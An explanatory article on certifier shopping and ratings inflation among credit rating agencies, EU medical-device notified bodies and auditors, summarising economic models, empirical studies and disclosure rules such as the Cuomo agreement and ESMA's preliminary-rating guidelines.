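# Certifier shopping: competition among credit rating agencies, notified bodies and AI auditors

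## Who certifies, who pays and who chooses

Certifier shopping means seeking or comparing opinions from several outside bodies and using the most favourable one. It can arise wherever a company needs outside approval to sell something and more than one body can give it. A certifier is any body whose opinion the company needs, such as a rating agency for a bond, an assessor for a medical device or an auditor for a set of accounts. Economists have studied the practice mostly in credit ratings, where they call it ratings shopping. Accountants call their version opinion shopping.

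In May 2004 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) lost the job of rating a large mortgage bond for the Japanese bank Mizuho to its rival Moody's. Six S&P analysts had worked on the deal through Golden Week, a run of public holidays in Japan. Both agencies had estimated how large a cushion against losses the bond needed, and S&P's figure was at least 10% higher. The deal's arranger had told S&P this and had gone through the differences item by item. By this account, Moody's wanted no cushion for the risk that borrowers' payments might get mixed up with the bank's own money, or for the risk that interest rates might rise after many of the loans had converted to fixed rates. An S&P employee wrote to two colleagues to ask what the agency should do, and suggested that in future it might allow for interest rate movements over the next three to five years only, and downgrade the bond later if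 rates went beyond a reasonable range.

The email is an exhibit in the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). It is S&P's account of what an arranger said, and an arranger has some interest in making the rival agency sound lenient. It also doesn't show which agency had the better estimate. But the seller could compare two certifiers' demands before committing to either, and the agency that lost immediately began to consider asking for less.

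### Ratings and the bonds behind them

Any certification involves three parties: the company that needs the approval, the certifier, and the people who rely on the result because they cannot easily check for themselves. In the Mizuho deal, these were the bank, the agencies, and the bond's buyers, who neither chose nor paid the agencies.

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a debt is to be repaid, on a letter scale from AAA down to C. Historically, investments rated AAA had an expected loss below 0.05%, and those rated BBB about 1%. Ratings of BBB- and above count as "investment grade". Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s. Since then the issuer, which sells the bond, has usually paid, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. At the height of the mortgage boom, the fee for one deal ran from $50,000 to more than $1 million. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) point out in *Did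 Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* that the issuer also decides which ratings the public sees. It can do this because, as Lee and Schantl (2017) describe, a firm sees a preliminary rating privately before deciding whether to buy the rating.

Mizuho's deal belonged to structured finance, in which bonds are paid from a pool of loans and divided into slices, or tranches, with a fixed order of payment. Suppose the pool holds $100 million of home loans. The top tranche is paid first and the others follow in order, while losses start at the bottom. If the bottom tranche is $7 million, its holders bear the first $7 million of losses and the tranches above lose nothing. Risky loans can therefore yield AAA bonds, because the agency estimates that losses will not use up the tranches below them. Issuers then repeated the process with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO might gather the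 BBB tranches from a hundred mortgage pools and slice those again, with a new AAA tranche on top.

Issuers and agencies bargain over the size of the cushion, or "credit enhancement". An issuer wants AAA and has to find out how much of the pool a given agency will let it sell under that grade. When S&P revised its model in July 2006, the cushion it required for pools of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) rose from about 7% to about 12%. On a $100 million pool, that moves $5 million from the rated bonds to the unrated bottom slice. Two agencies can therefore give the same grade but differ a good deal in strictness, meaning how likely each is to refuse or mark down the same product. Ray McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, complained in an email quoted in Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* that the market awarded work "based on the lowest credit enhancement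 needed for the highest rating".

Some of the demand for high ratings comes from law. The Subcommittee's memorandum describes US state and federal rules that limit how many bonds below investment grade a pension fund, insurer or bank may hold, and that require banks to hold more capital against riskier bonds. Insurers, too, must hold less capital against bonds with better ratings. Investors may therefore need a bond to have a high rating to satisfy the rules, even if they put little trust in the rating as information. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that these rules increase the gains from ratings shopping but do not cause it, since an issuer benefits from a flattering rating whenever buyers believe it.

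### Notified bodies and auditors

For many products that could injure people, EU law requires an outside assessment before sale, and the assessor is usually a private organisation. A maker of hip implants or pacemakers applies to a notified body, so called because a member state designates it and notifies the European Commission. The notified body examines the technical documents and the manufacturer's quality system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it throughout the EU, whichever country designated the notified body. The manufacturer chooses among the notified bodies designated for its type of product and pays the fees, while patients, surgeons and hospitals rely on the assessment.

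Manufacturers have no such choice in the United States, where a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, itself assesses whether a company may market a device (Cohen 2012, *Notified bodies*). A CE certificate also differs from a bond rating because it is close to pass or fail. When a grade looks generous, a bond buyer can demand a higher yield, but a patient can't make a similar adjustment because they either get the implant or don't.

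A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture. Listed companies must have this done every year. The company pays, and its board chooses the audit firm, usually through a committee of directors and often with a shareholder vote to confirm the choice. Lenders and future shareholders rely on the opinion but have no say in who gives it. Companies fear a qualified opinion, or a paragraph doubting that they will survive the coming year. A company has one auditor at a time, so it cannot collect three opinions and publish the best, but it can replace its auditor.

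There are decent reasons to let companies choose their certifier. If there is only one, its delays hold up everyone, and a company whose good product is wrongly refused can't get a second opinion. Rivals can compete on price and speed as well as on leniency. In April 2007, for example, S&P lost the job of rating a $4 billion loan pool because it would not cut its fee from $1.4 million to $1.1 million. Rivals can also specialise. A 2025 staff report on rating agencies from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that DBRS, an agency far smaller than the big three of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, rated about 94% by value of the student loan bonds issued in the first half of 2024. That may reflect expertise or an easier standard, and we can't tell which from market share alone. The preamble to the US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 lists competition among the means of improving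 ratings. Cohen reports that in a 2011 debate in the US Congress, some speakers thought the European device system was slick and efficient, while others thought it was opaque and patchy.

### What counts as shopping

People use "shopping" to describe several kinds of behaviour and to explain ratings that were simply wrong. It helps to distinguish four cases, because each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

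Selective disclosure means publishing favourable opinions without revealing unfavourable ones to the people who rely on them. It doesn't require any certifier to act improperly. Suppose three agencies each make an honest estimate, one slightly too high by chance and another slightly too low, and the issuer publishes only the highest. Published ratings will then be too high on average, even though each agency's estimates are right on average. Skreta and Veldkamp derive this result formally.

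Catering is a certifier relaxing its own standard to win or keep a client, as the S&P employee proposed after the Mizuho loss. Publishing every opinion would not prevent it, because all the certifiers may have relaxed their standards. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies rating CDOs adjusted ratings upward, beyond what their own models gave, when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They also found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two. Selective disclosure alone should produce the reverse, because a tranche with a single rating is more likely to have had a bad one left out. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with one rater were more likely to be downgraded, which fits selective disclosure. Catering and selective disclosure probably both occurred,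 but more than 80% of the tranches in that study had two or three raters, which limits how much hidden ratings can explain.

A company that may use only one certifier at a time can shop by applying elsewhere after a refusal, or when it expects one. A switch proves little by itself, because the refusal may have been mistaken or the client may have left over the fee or the wait. It matters whether the new certifier knew about the refusal and whether it applied an easier standard.

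Honest error can also produce ratings that are too high, and afterwards it can look very like shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* offers anecdotal evidence that one main cause of the bad ratings before 2008 was reliance on statistical models that ignored how a weak economy makes many borrowers default together. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that independent mistakes scatter in both directions, so honest error can explain ratings that were too high across the board only if the agencies made the same mistake. That is quite possible, but telling a shared mistake from shared catering requires evidence of what the agencies' staff believed at the time.

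### Six conditions for shopping

A company can shop only if it has a choice and the certifiers would answer differently. How much harm follows depends on who learns of the other answers, and on what a wrong answer costs the certifier that gave it. Later sections test each market against these six conditions:

1. The client chooses the certifier. Where a regulator assigns the certifier, or does the assessment itself, the client has nothing to compare.

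2. The client pays. Payment gives the certifier a reason to please, most of all when the fee depends on the client accepting the result. Changing the payer brings other conflicts, though. SEC staff note that an investor who subscribes to an agency's ratings may gain from a low rating on a bond it is about to buy, since the yield will be higher, and that an investor who commissions a rating to set its own capital requirement would rather have a high one.

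3. Certifiers differ in judgment or standards. For a simple bond, agencies tend to reach nearly the same answer and the issuer gains little by looking around. Mark Adelson, a structured finance researcher at the bank Nomura, told Congress in 2007 that with many securitisations reasonable professionals could start from the same facts and reach different conclusions. Honest disagreement of this kind is enough.

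4. Unfavourable opinions stay hidden. A law that simply orders companies to disclose them is harder to write than it sounds. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that informal advice shades into a rating with no clear line between them, and that an issuer can make a tiny change to a bond so that the unwelcome rating no longer applies to it.

5. Users cannot or do not discount for this. If bond buyers know that they are seeing the best of several ratings, they can mark the price down. Patients have no equivalent. An insurer may see through a flattering rating perfectly well and still want it, because the rating lowers the capital it must hold; the people exposed are then its policyholders.

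6. A lenient certifier loses little when it is wrong. Lost reputation, lawsuits and penalties from regulators could all make leniency expensive, if they arrive. In April 2007 an S&P analyst wrote of deals like one called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 that they were "likely not to perform". S&P rated it anyway, as did Moody's, and about six months later it defaulted. A hedge fund that had bought into it sued the agencies and UBS, the bank behind the deal. The court ordered UBS to set aside $35 million for a possible award, but by then the agencies were no longer defendants.

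## Publishing only the best of several opinions

In the years before 2008, a bank putting together a mortgage bond could get preliminary ratings from several agencies before it owed any of them a fee. The bank sent each agency data on the loans and a proposed set of tranches, and each agency ran its model and indicated what rating it would give if hired. The bank then hired the agency or agencies with the most favourable answers. Only those agencies published ratings and were paid, and investors did not learn that the bank had asked the others. The New York Sun's *Cuomo, Wall Street Agree On Mortgage Debt Overhaul* reported that banks had gone to all three big agencies but had used and paid for only the most optimistic rating. This slightly oversimplifies, since most structured finance tranches carried two or three ratings, but an issuer that wants two ratings can still drop the worst of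 three.

The preliminary answer was often the start of a negotiation. Skreta and Veldkamp describe how a second agency might tell the issuer that adding a few more low-risk assets would earn the grade the issuer wanted. The issuer would make the change and sell the altered bond, which the first agency had never rated.

### How far the best opinion strays from the truth

Suppose each agency's estimate is the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s, so no agency is biased. The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is unbiased and the gap averages 1.13s, so the higher estimate overstates the truth by 0.56s on average. The overstatement rises to 0.85s for the best of three and 1.16s for the best of five, so the second opinion adds more to it than any later one. If an issuer gets three ratings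 and drops the lowest, the two it publishes are still 0.42s too high on average.

In structured finance, the favourable opinion is the one that requires the smallest cushion. If a pool needs a 10% cushion for its top tranche to deserve AAA, and s is 2 percentage points, the lower of two estimates averages 8.9%, the lowest of three 8.3% and the lowest of five 7.7%. On a $100 million pool, an issuer with two agencies to choose from therefore sells, on average, about $1.1 million more under the AAA label than it should.

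The same thing happens with pass/fail certificates. If each assessor wrongly passes a dangerous product one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a manufacturer that keeps applying until one assessor passes it can get a dangerous product certified 19% of the time with two assessors, 27% with three and 41% with five.

Real agencies' errors are correlated, because they use the same loan data and similar models. We can split each agency's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. If the errors have correlation r, each agency's own part has standard deviation s√(1−r). Choosing among agencies doesn't change the shared part, so the figures above are multiplied by √(1−r). With r = 0.9, this factor is 0.32 and the two-agency figure falls from 0.56s to about 0.18s. In the cushion example, the lower of two estimates would then average 9.6%.

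Selective disclosure matters most where honest experts disagree widely. If the agencies before 2008 shared a large mistake, choosing the best of three ratings would have added only a little to it, which limits how much selective disclosure can explain.

### Complexity, extra agencies and who pays

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s, but complaints that ratings were systematically inflated came some thirty years later. Skreta and Veldkamp thought it implausible that investors had needed that long to notice, and suggested instead that the assets being rated had become more complex. Issuance of CDOs built from structured finance bonds rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, and these were much harder to rate than ordinary corporate bonds.

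In their model, an issuer knows what an asset will pay and auctions it to risk-averse investors who do not. Two agencies each offer a rating equal to the true payoff plus an unbiased error. The issuer can buy one preliminary rating, look at it, decide whether to buy another, and then pay a further fee for each rating it publishes. A more complex asset is by definition one whose ratings contain more error, so complexity is s in the calculations above.

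An issuer holding two ratings has a reason to publish both, because more information makes the asset less risky to buyers and they will pay more for it. It also has a reason to hide the lower one, because a low rating reduces what buyers expect to receive. Call the higher rating H and the lower L. Investors start out expecting a payoff of m, with variance V. Leaving the publication fee aside, the issuer gains from publishing both only if

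a × x > (m − L)/V + (H − L)/s²

where a is the investors' aversion to risk and x the amount of the asset for sale. The left side reflects how much buyers value a reduction in uncertainty. The right side is the cost of the bad news. It rises as the low rating falls further below what investors had expected, and as the two ratings move apart.

If the asset is worth what investors expected, L is on average 0.56s below m and H is on average 0.56s above it, so the right side becomes 0.56s/V + 1.13/s. This sum is large when s is very small or very large, and smaller in between. So the issuer of a very simple bond may well publish only one rating, but the hidden one is almost identical and nobody is misled. When the issuer of a complex bond does the same, the hidden rating may be much worse.

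Complexity also affects how many preliminary ratings an issuer buys. In the paper's numerical example, the issuer buys one rating at first, two as complexity grows, then one again, and finally none, because the ratings are so noisy that investors ignore them. The average inflation of published ratings rises with complexity, then collapses when issuers stop buying ratings. Issuers who can choose an asset's complexity may therefore prefer a more complex one, which gives them a wider spread of opinions to pick from. If the law required them to publish every opinion, they would prefer the simpler asset.

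Skreta and Veldkamp prove that when issuers publish only the best rating, adding agencies can increase the inflation and never reduces it. Inflation stays the same if issuers don't consult the new agencies, but competition may also make preliminary ratings cheaper, and then issuers would collect more of them. This result weakens the case for reforms like the 2006 US Act, which relied partly on competition to improve ratings, though the proof covers only inflation caused by selection.

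Making investors pay would remove the problem in the model, since an investor deciding what to bid has no reason to ignore an unfavourable rating. This holds even for investors who may buy only investment-grade bonds and would therefore like a generous rating, because they still use everything they know when they bid. But there might then be no ratings to buy. Suppose a rating costs $1 million to produce and each of 100 investors would gain $50,000 from seeing it. If all of them buy, each pays $10,000 and comes out $40,000 ahead. An investor who expects nobody else to buy would have to pay the full $1 million, and so doesn't buy either. Investors can also wait for others to pay and then infer the rating from the bond's price. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that the market for ratings could collapse, and that inflated ratings may be better than none. They think large institutions, which buy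 most complex bonds, might find a rating worth paying for alone. They also consider a single regulated agency that rates everything, which would end shopping but have little reason to do the work well.

### Investors who allow for selection

Published ratings are too high on average whatever investors believe. Bond prices are also too high, but only if investors take the ratings at face value, as Skreta and Veldkamp assume they do. They argue that investors had learned from simple bonds, whose ratings were about right, and needed years of results from complex bonds to detect the difference. In slides from 2008, Skreta and Veldkamp said that prices would not have risen if investors had observed the growth in complexity, and that the slides were not meant to prove that inflation had occurred. They also acknowledge in their paper that the crisis itself might cure the problem, if investors learned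 to assume that the issuer of a bond with few ratings was hiding others.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, replaced naive investors with ones who understand exactly what issuers are doing. The agencies again report honestly, and the issuer begins with no private knowledge of its project. The outcome depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer approached.

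Selective disclosure stops working if investors know that an issuer bought a rating it did not publish. They will assume that the unpublished rating was as bad as it could be, so any issuer whose unpublished rating was better than that gains by publishing it. Economists call this unravelling, and it ends with issuers publishing every rating they buy. The argument depends on publication being free once the issuer has paid for the rating.

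If investors can't see which agencies an issuer approached, they can't tell whether a single high rating means that it asked only one agency or that it asked two and hid the lower rating. In the paper's numerical example, 40% of projects are good, and each agency judges a project correctly 90% of the time. A project costs 1 to carry out and returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. After one high rating, a project is worth 1.71 on average. A high and a low rating cancel out, leaving a value of 0.80, which is less than the cost.

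In the model's equilibrium for one set of costs, issuers with one high rating buy a second 68% of the time. About 31% of projects with a single published high rating then also have an unpublished low one. Investors allow for this and pay about 1.43 instead of 1.71, so they break even on average. But projects worth 0.80 still go ahead, because their owners can sell them for 1.43, while issuers who stopped at one high rating get less than their projects are worth. About 29% of projects with a single published high rating fail, compared with 14% if there were no hidden ratings.

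Publishing only the best of several ratings can do harm even when investors are rational, though investors lose money systematically only if they are naive. Rational investors discount the published ratings, which passes the cost back to issuers, and some of the money goes into bad projects and unnecessary ratings. Discounting also doesn't help where regulation relies on the letter grade.

Agencies are unlikely to become transparent voluntarily. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that an issuer will pay more for a rating it can secretly withhold, and that an agency in a transparent market can therefore profit by offering secrecy. Issuers pay these fees, and as a group they would be better off if they could not shop for ratings in private.

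In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) ask more generally why certifiers don't disclose which applicants they reject. One reason is that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Another is that secrecy strengthens the position of a demanding certifier. If its rejections are hidden, any seller with a certificate from a less demanding certifier may have been rejected by the demanding one, and sellers will try harder to avoid that suspicion. In an earlier version of the paper, sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that hides its rejections, and Farhi and colleagues find conditions under which they then apply to less and less demanding ones.

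In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi and colleagues find that a law making certifiers name the applicants they had rejected would benefit sellers. Buyers would be less informed about quality, and the overall effect on them is ambiguous. This appears to conflict with Sangiorgi and Spatt's result, but the markets differ. Sangiorgi and Spatt's agencies are equally accurate and investors combine their findings, whereas Farhi and colleagues' sellers apply to a lower-ranked certifier after each rejection. A disclosure rule that suits bond ratings may not suit a market where companies apply to one body after another.

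### A test on corporate bonds

In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Mathias Kronlund (2020) looked for selection in the corporate bond market. High published ratings alone would not show selection, because strong companies deserve them. He therefore estimated how the agencies' ratings of the same company systematically differ. If Moody's usually rates a company's bonds higher than S&P does, Moody's is the more favorable agency for that company, whether the company is strong or weak. For another company, S&P may be the more favorable one. Kronlund could then check which agencies rated each company's new bonds.

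New bonds were more likely to carry a rating from an agency that was friendly to the company, and the pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Both effects were strongest for complex bonds that are harder to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts.

Kronlund found that bonds with more generous ratings were more likely to be downgraded or to default than their ratings implied. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for some apparent ratings shopping, which is that a company might choose the agency that understands its business best, and that agency might rate it higher because it is right.

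He also found that investors demanded higher yields on these bonds, so they did not take the ratings at face value. Corporate bond investors, at least, therefore behaved more like the investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model than those in Skreta and Veldkamp's. We can infer less about mortgage bonds from this, because buyers of corporate debt can study an agency's record with the same company over many years, while buyers of a new kind of CDO had no such record.

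### Charging for preliminary ratings and disclosing them

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, reached an agreement with S&P, Moody's and Fitch that covered preliminary ratings. According to his announcement, published by Mondo Visione as *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), investment banks had been getting free previews from several agencies and hiring the one with the best assessment. The agencies agreed to charge for reviewing a mortgage bond whether or not the bank hired them. They also agreed to disclose every deal that banks submitted for initial review, so investors could tell when an issuer had sought a rating and decided against using it.

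Charging for reviews makes collecting opinions more expensive, but an issuer that has paid for three still gains by publishing only the best. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that such fees reduce the incentive to shop without removing it, and note that the agreement still let agencies charge again for publication. Rhode's *An agency for change* reported at the time that other critics objected that the agencies would still depend on payment for their ratings. The promise to disclose submissions is closer to the remedy implied by Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. But according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, the agreement ran for only 42 months, with six months allowed for implementation, and these provisions covered only bonds backed by non-prime mortgages. The mortgage industry had already collapsed, so there were few new bonds of that kind for the agreement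 to cover.

In October 2009 the SEC proposed a broader rule, this time placing the duty to disclose on issuers. A company that used a rating to sell securities in a registered offering would have had to disclose any final ratings it had obtained but not used, and any preliminary ratings from agencies other than the one that supplied the final rating. SEC staff said the disclosure of preliminary ratings was limited in this way to avoid discouraging ordinary conversations between companies and the agencies that already rated them. The rule would also have applied if a company mentioned its rating only in conversation with buyers, or left its underwriter to mention it.

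The SEC never adopted the rule. Sangiorgi and Spatt explain that it became a lower priority after Congress left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, which required the SEC to write many other rules. The US disclosure rules that took effect in June 2015 apply only after an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating, so they don't cover agencies the issuer consulted and then dropped.

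A 2009 EU regulation requires each rating agency to disclose on its website every issuer or bond submitted to it for an initial review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hires it. Lawmakers initially had structured finance in mind and later extended the rule to other debt. In its *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2021), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, reported that they disagreed about what counted as a preliminary rating, published at different times and scattered the information across their websites, sometimes behind a registration page. EACRA (2021), responding to ESMA's consultation, noted that one dominant agency made disclosures only where it did not end up publishing a rating. Investors could not use the lists to check whether an issuer had shopped, and ESMA could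 not work out how common shopping was.

Guidelines in force since July 2022 require an agency to list a contact if it has assessed an issuer or bond and expressed the result on its normal rating scale, indicating the public rating it would give. Each agency publishes its list on the first Wednesday of the month in a standard format, and readers don't have to register to see it. The list gives the name of the issuer or bond, an identifying code where available, the type of asset and the date. It need not give the preliminary rating. ESMA had argued in its consultation that investors could not interpret that rating without a lot more information about what the agency had assessed. If Sangiorgi and Spatt are right that investors can infer bad news from the contact alone, leaving out the rating need not matter much.

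Timing is a more serious weakness. An agency may delay an entry that could reveal a deal the issuer has not yet announced. It then has until 30 days after the end of the month in which another agency published a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency reviews a bond on 15 March and a rival publishes a rating on 25 May. The first agency has until 30 June to add the bond to its list, which it publishes in early July. Someone who bought the bond in May because of the rival's rating learns of the first agency's review too late. One respondent to the consultation made this objection, but ESMA left that part of the text unchanged because nobody had identified a conflict with other rules. Later buyers can still use the list if they are willing to compare it with those of all the other agencies. Agencies don't have to list advice that avoids the rating scale, so they can still give the informal hints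 that Skreta and Veldkamp expected to defeat a disclosure law.

Disclosure might also change how agencies behave. *What if I knew you did it?* (Ronchetti, 2018) models the EU disclosure duty with two competing agencies. When investigating an issuer is costly, the duty has no effect. When it is cheap, the duty makes the first agency less likely to investigate, and the second more or less likely depending on its reputation. In a companion model with one agency, Ronchetti (2018) found that disclosure led the agency to give good preliminary ratings more often. As a result, fewer good projects went unfunded, but more bad ones were funded.

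Several agencies told ESMA that tracking their rivals' ratings every month would cost more than the disclosures were worth. One respondent suggested that ESMA's reporting system, to which agencies already submit data, could automatically match preliminary ratings with published ones. ESMA agreed to look into this and said it might eventually publish the information itself.

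## How competition for clients lowers a certifier's standards

Lists of preliminary ratings are of little use against catering, in which a certifier approves a product it believes or suspects is bad. Economists usually explain catering as a choice between a fee now and a reputation that brings in fees later.

### The fee against the reputation

Suppose a certifier earns a fee f only if its opinion is favourable, and it is examining a product that it believes is bad. If it approves the product, there is a probability d that the product fails and that people then stop trusting the certifier, which costs it future profits worth R. It gains f for certain and loses dR on average, so it inflates its opinion when

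f > dR

In an example with invented numbers, f = 1 and d = 0.1. A monopolist with R = 12 would lose 1.2 on average by inflating, which is more than the fee, so it stays honest. If a rival takes half the market, R falls to 6 and the expected loss to 0.6. That is less than the fee, which is still 1, so the certifier now inflates, even though its methods and the chance of exposure haven't changed.

Competition may also lower the fee. If f fell to 0.5 while R stayed at 6, the certifier would be honest again. But R consists of future fees, so if later clients also pay the lower price, R falls to 3, the expected loss falls to 0.3, and the certifier still inflates. If we ignore costs, R equals N × f, where N is the number of future jobs the certifier would lose in a scandal. The fee then cancels out, and the certifier inflates when dN is less than 1. A price war alone therefore doesn't make the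 certifier more honest, but a rival that takes away future jobs lowers N and makes inflation more likely.

Lower fees can even make a certifier easier to bribe, because they reduce the profits it would risk by accepting a bribe but don't necessarily reduce the bribe itself. *Credit rating industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), cites a 2005 model by Roland Strausz in which lower fees have this effect.

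None of this works if d is zero. In *Believe Only What You See*, Elamin compares an agency whose ratings nobody can verify with one whose ratings investors can sometimes verify. The first never reveals what it knows, while the second can be fully honest however small the chance of verification, provided it is patient enough for a large R to make up for a small d. Elamin thinks this is why rating agencies did better with ordinary bonds than with structured finance.

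### Investors who believe the rating

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) explain where a rating agency's fee comes from. In their model, half of investments are good and never default, and half are bad and default with probability p. An agency posts its fee, examines an investment, and gets a signal of its quality that is right with probability e. It proposes a rating to the issuer, which decides whether to buy and publish it. The issuer sets a price, and each investor buys two units, one or none. Investors require a higher return on the second unit, so they want two only if they think the investment is good.

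Some investors are trusting and take any published rating at face value. If they see no rating, they still think the odds are even. Bolton and colleagues have in mind people like pension fund managers, whose pay hardly depends on how the bonds perform. The other investors are sophisticated: they can't see the agency's signal, but they understand the agency's incentives and ignore a good rating from one that would have given it to any bond.

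Bolton and colleagues assume that if an investment with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency had seen a bad signal. Investors forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency lied, they ignore all its later ratings and it loses ρ (R in the simple rule). Bolton and colleagues admit this is an extreme assumption, since in practice it is hard to establish even afterwards whether an agency misled anyone. An investment that looks bad is bad with probability e and then defaults with probability p, so d = ep.

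No issuer will pay for a bad rating. An issuer will pay for an inflated one because it can then sell two units to each trusting investor, instead of one unit to everybody at a lower total price. The most the agency can charge is the difference between these two sums, so it inflates when

2αV_G − V_0 > epρ

where α is the share of investors who are trusting, V_G the price per unit that they will pay after a good rating, and V_0 the price that any investor will pay for a single unrated unit.

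Suppose each unit returns 100 unless it defaults, p is 0.5 and e is 0.96. Investors require 49 from the first unit and 78 from the second. After a good rating, a trusting investor expects 98 per unit and will buy two units at 20 each. Without a rating, investors expect 75 per unit and will buy one at 26. If 80% of investors are trusting, an inflated rating earns the issuer 32 instead of 26, so the agency can charge 6, and it inflates if its reputation is worth less than 12.5. If 90% are trusting, the agency can charge 10 and inflates if its reputation is worth less than about 21. An agency with a reputation worth 15 would be honest when 80% are trusting and inflate when 90% are. Below 65%, the issuer would do better without a rating, so it has no reason to pay for a false one.

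Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in a boom, partly because fewer investors then check what they are buying. Defaults are also rarer, so an agency is less likely to get caught. Towards the end of a boom, an agency also has less to lose from being caught, because it has a lot of business now and expects less later. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also find that ratings are less accurate in booms than in recessions. This effect can be weaker when economic conditions tend to persist, presumably because an agency in a boom then expects plenty of future business and wants to protect it.

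In the model, better rating methods have no clear effect on agencies' honesty. They make a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the fee an agency can charge for a false one, but they also make an investment the agency privately thinks is bad more likely to default.

### Why two agencies can be worse than one

In this model, unlike in the illustration with f and R, a second agency can do harm without making the agencies less honest. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each of the two agencies can charge only for the small amount its own rating adds. In the example with 80% trusting investors, the fee for an inflated rating falls from 6 to about 3. The lower fee reduces the temptation to inflate, though an agency that shares the market probably also has less future profit to protect.

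Bolton and colleagues check which effect is larger in a model with two periods, where an agency caught inflating a rating in the first loses its fee in the second. Competition reduces both fees in the same proportion, so a monopolist and a duopolist inflate ratings under the same condition. In the example, either would inflate unless the second period, which stands for the agency's whole future, counted at least 2.1 times as much as the first. The issuer can hire both agencies, so the second agency lowers the price of a rating without taking jobs from the first.

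A second agency does harm because it lets the issuer disclose ratings selectively. Suppose both agencies in the example are honest. They will disagree about 7.7% of investments. When they do, their signals cancel out and the investment is worth 75 per unit on average, but the issuer publishes only the good rating, so trusting investors buy two units as if each were worth 98. The second unit returns 75, less than the 78 these investors would have required. The price is also too high for sophisticated investors, who would have bought one unit for less. A monopolist issues only one rating, so the issuer can't choose between conflicting ones. Bolton and colleagues prove that total surplus is always higher with one honest agency than with two.

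The proof assumes that trusting investors are numerous. In the example they must make up about three quarters of the market, and the model's assumptions always require at least half. This may be reasonable for buyers of AAA mortgage bonds before 2008, many of whom bought for regulatory reasons. It is less plausible for the corporate bond investors Kronlund studied, who demanded higher yields on bonds with flattering ratings.

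The model also implies that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, even when issuers disclose ratings selectively. An agency that inflates is worse than no agency, because trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated ones buy nothing. Some shopping would therefore be worth tolerating if the entry of new agencies did make agencies honest.

Bolton and colleagues want issuers to pay before the agency proposes a rating, so that the fee doesn't depend on the rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide bad ones, so Bolton and colleagues would also have agencies publish every rating that an issuer pays for. In their model, the two rules together produce the best outcome that the agencies' information allows.

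An agency that is paid upfront, whatever rating it gives, has little reason to work hard. If good analysis is expensive and nobody can check it, the agency might as well assign ratings at random, and issuers who foresee this won't hire it. Fees that depend on the rating at least reward accuracy that investors can observe, since investors will pay more for bonds rated by a better model. Bolton and colleagues therefore add a third measure, regulatory oversight of rating methods. They concede that upfront fees may also fail because an issuer that deals with the same agencies year after year can reward a generous rating with the next deal.

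### Reputations that grow and then get spent

Bolton and colleagues assume a value for reputation for most of their paper. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let it change over time. In their model, an agency is either committed to telling the truth or an opportunist, and its reputation is the probability investors assign to its being committed to the truth. If a project gets a low rating, it doesn't go ahead and the agency earns nothing. Jeon and Lovo explain that the fee for a high rating rises with the agency's reputation, so a better reputation makes honesty more valuable to an opportunist but also gives it more to gain by cheating.

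Whether an opportunistic agency rates honestly depends on where its income comes from. It rates complex products honestly if enough of its income comes from other work, such as rating simple bonds, because a scandal over a small part of its business would put all its income at risk. If complex products are a major source of income, it sometimes inflates their ratings whatever its reputation, and always does so once its reputation is good enough. The agency can then cycle between earning trust with accurate ratings and using it up by selling inflated ones.

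In this model, the agency with the best reputation is the one to worry about, which counts against the agencies' frequent argument that they would never endanger their good name. Mathis and colleagues report that, other things being equal, the three main agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing proportion of subprime mortgage bonds over the eight years before their paper. This fits the model's prediction, but a mistake about house prices shared by all three agencies could also explain it. Mathis and colleagues propose that issuers pay a central platform, which would deal with the agencies for them.

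Reputation can also fail because clients and investors want different things. A company usually knows how good its own project is, so it can recognise a generous rating. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Sivan Frenkel in which an agency uses this to build two reputations, one with investors for accuracy and a private one with repeat clients for leniency. The private reputation attracts business without damaging the agency's reputation with investors, at least until enough of the projects fail.

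*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) adds a rival agency to the model of Mathis and colleagues. Each issuer may approach only one agency, so selective disclosure is impossible and any inflation comes from agencies catering to issuers. Both agencies know for certain whether a project is good. The agency with the better reputation has part of the market to itself, because investors will finance the most expensive projects only if it rates them well. The two agencies share the rest of the market equally.

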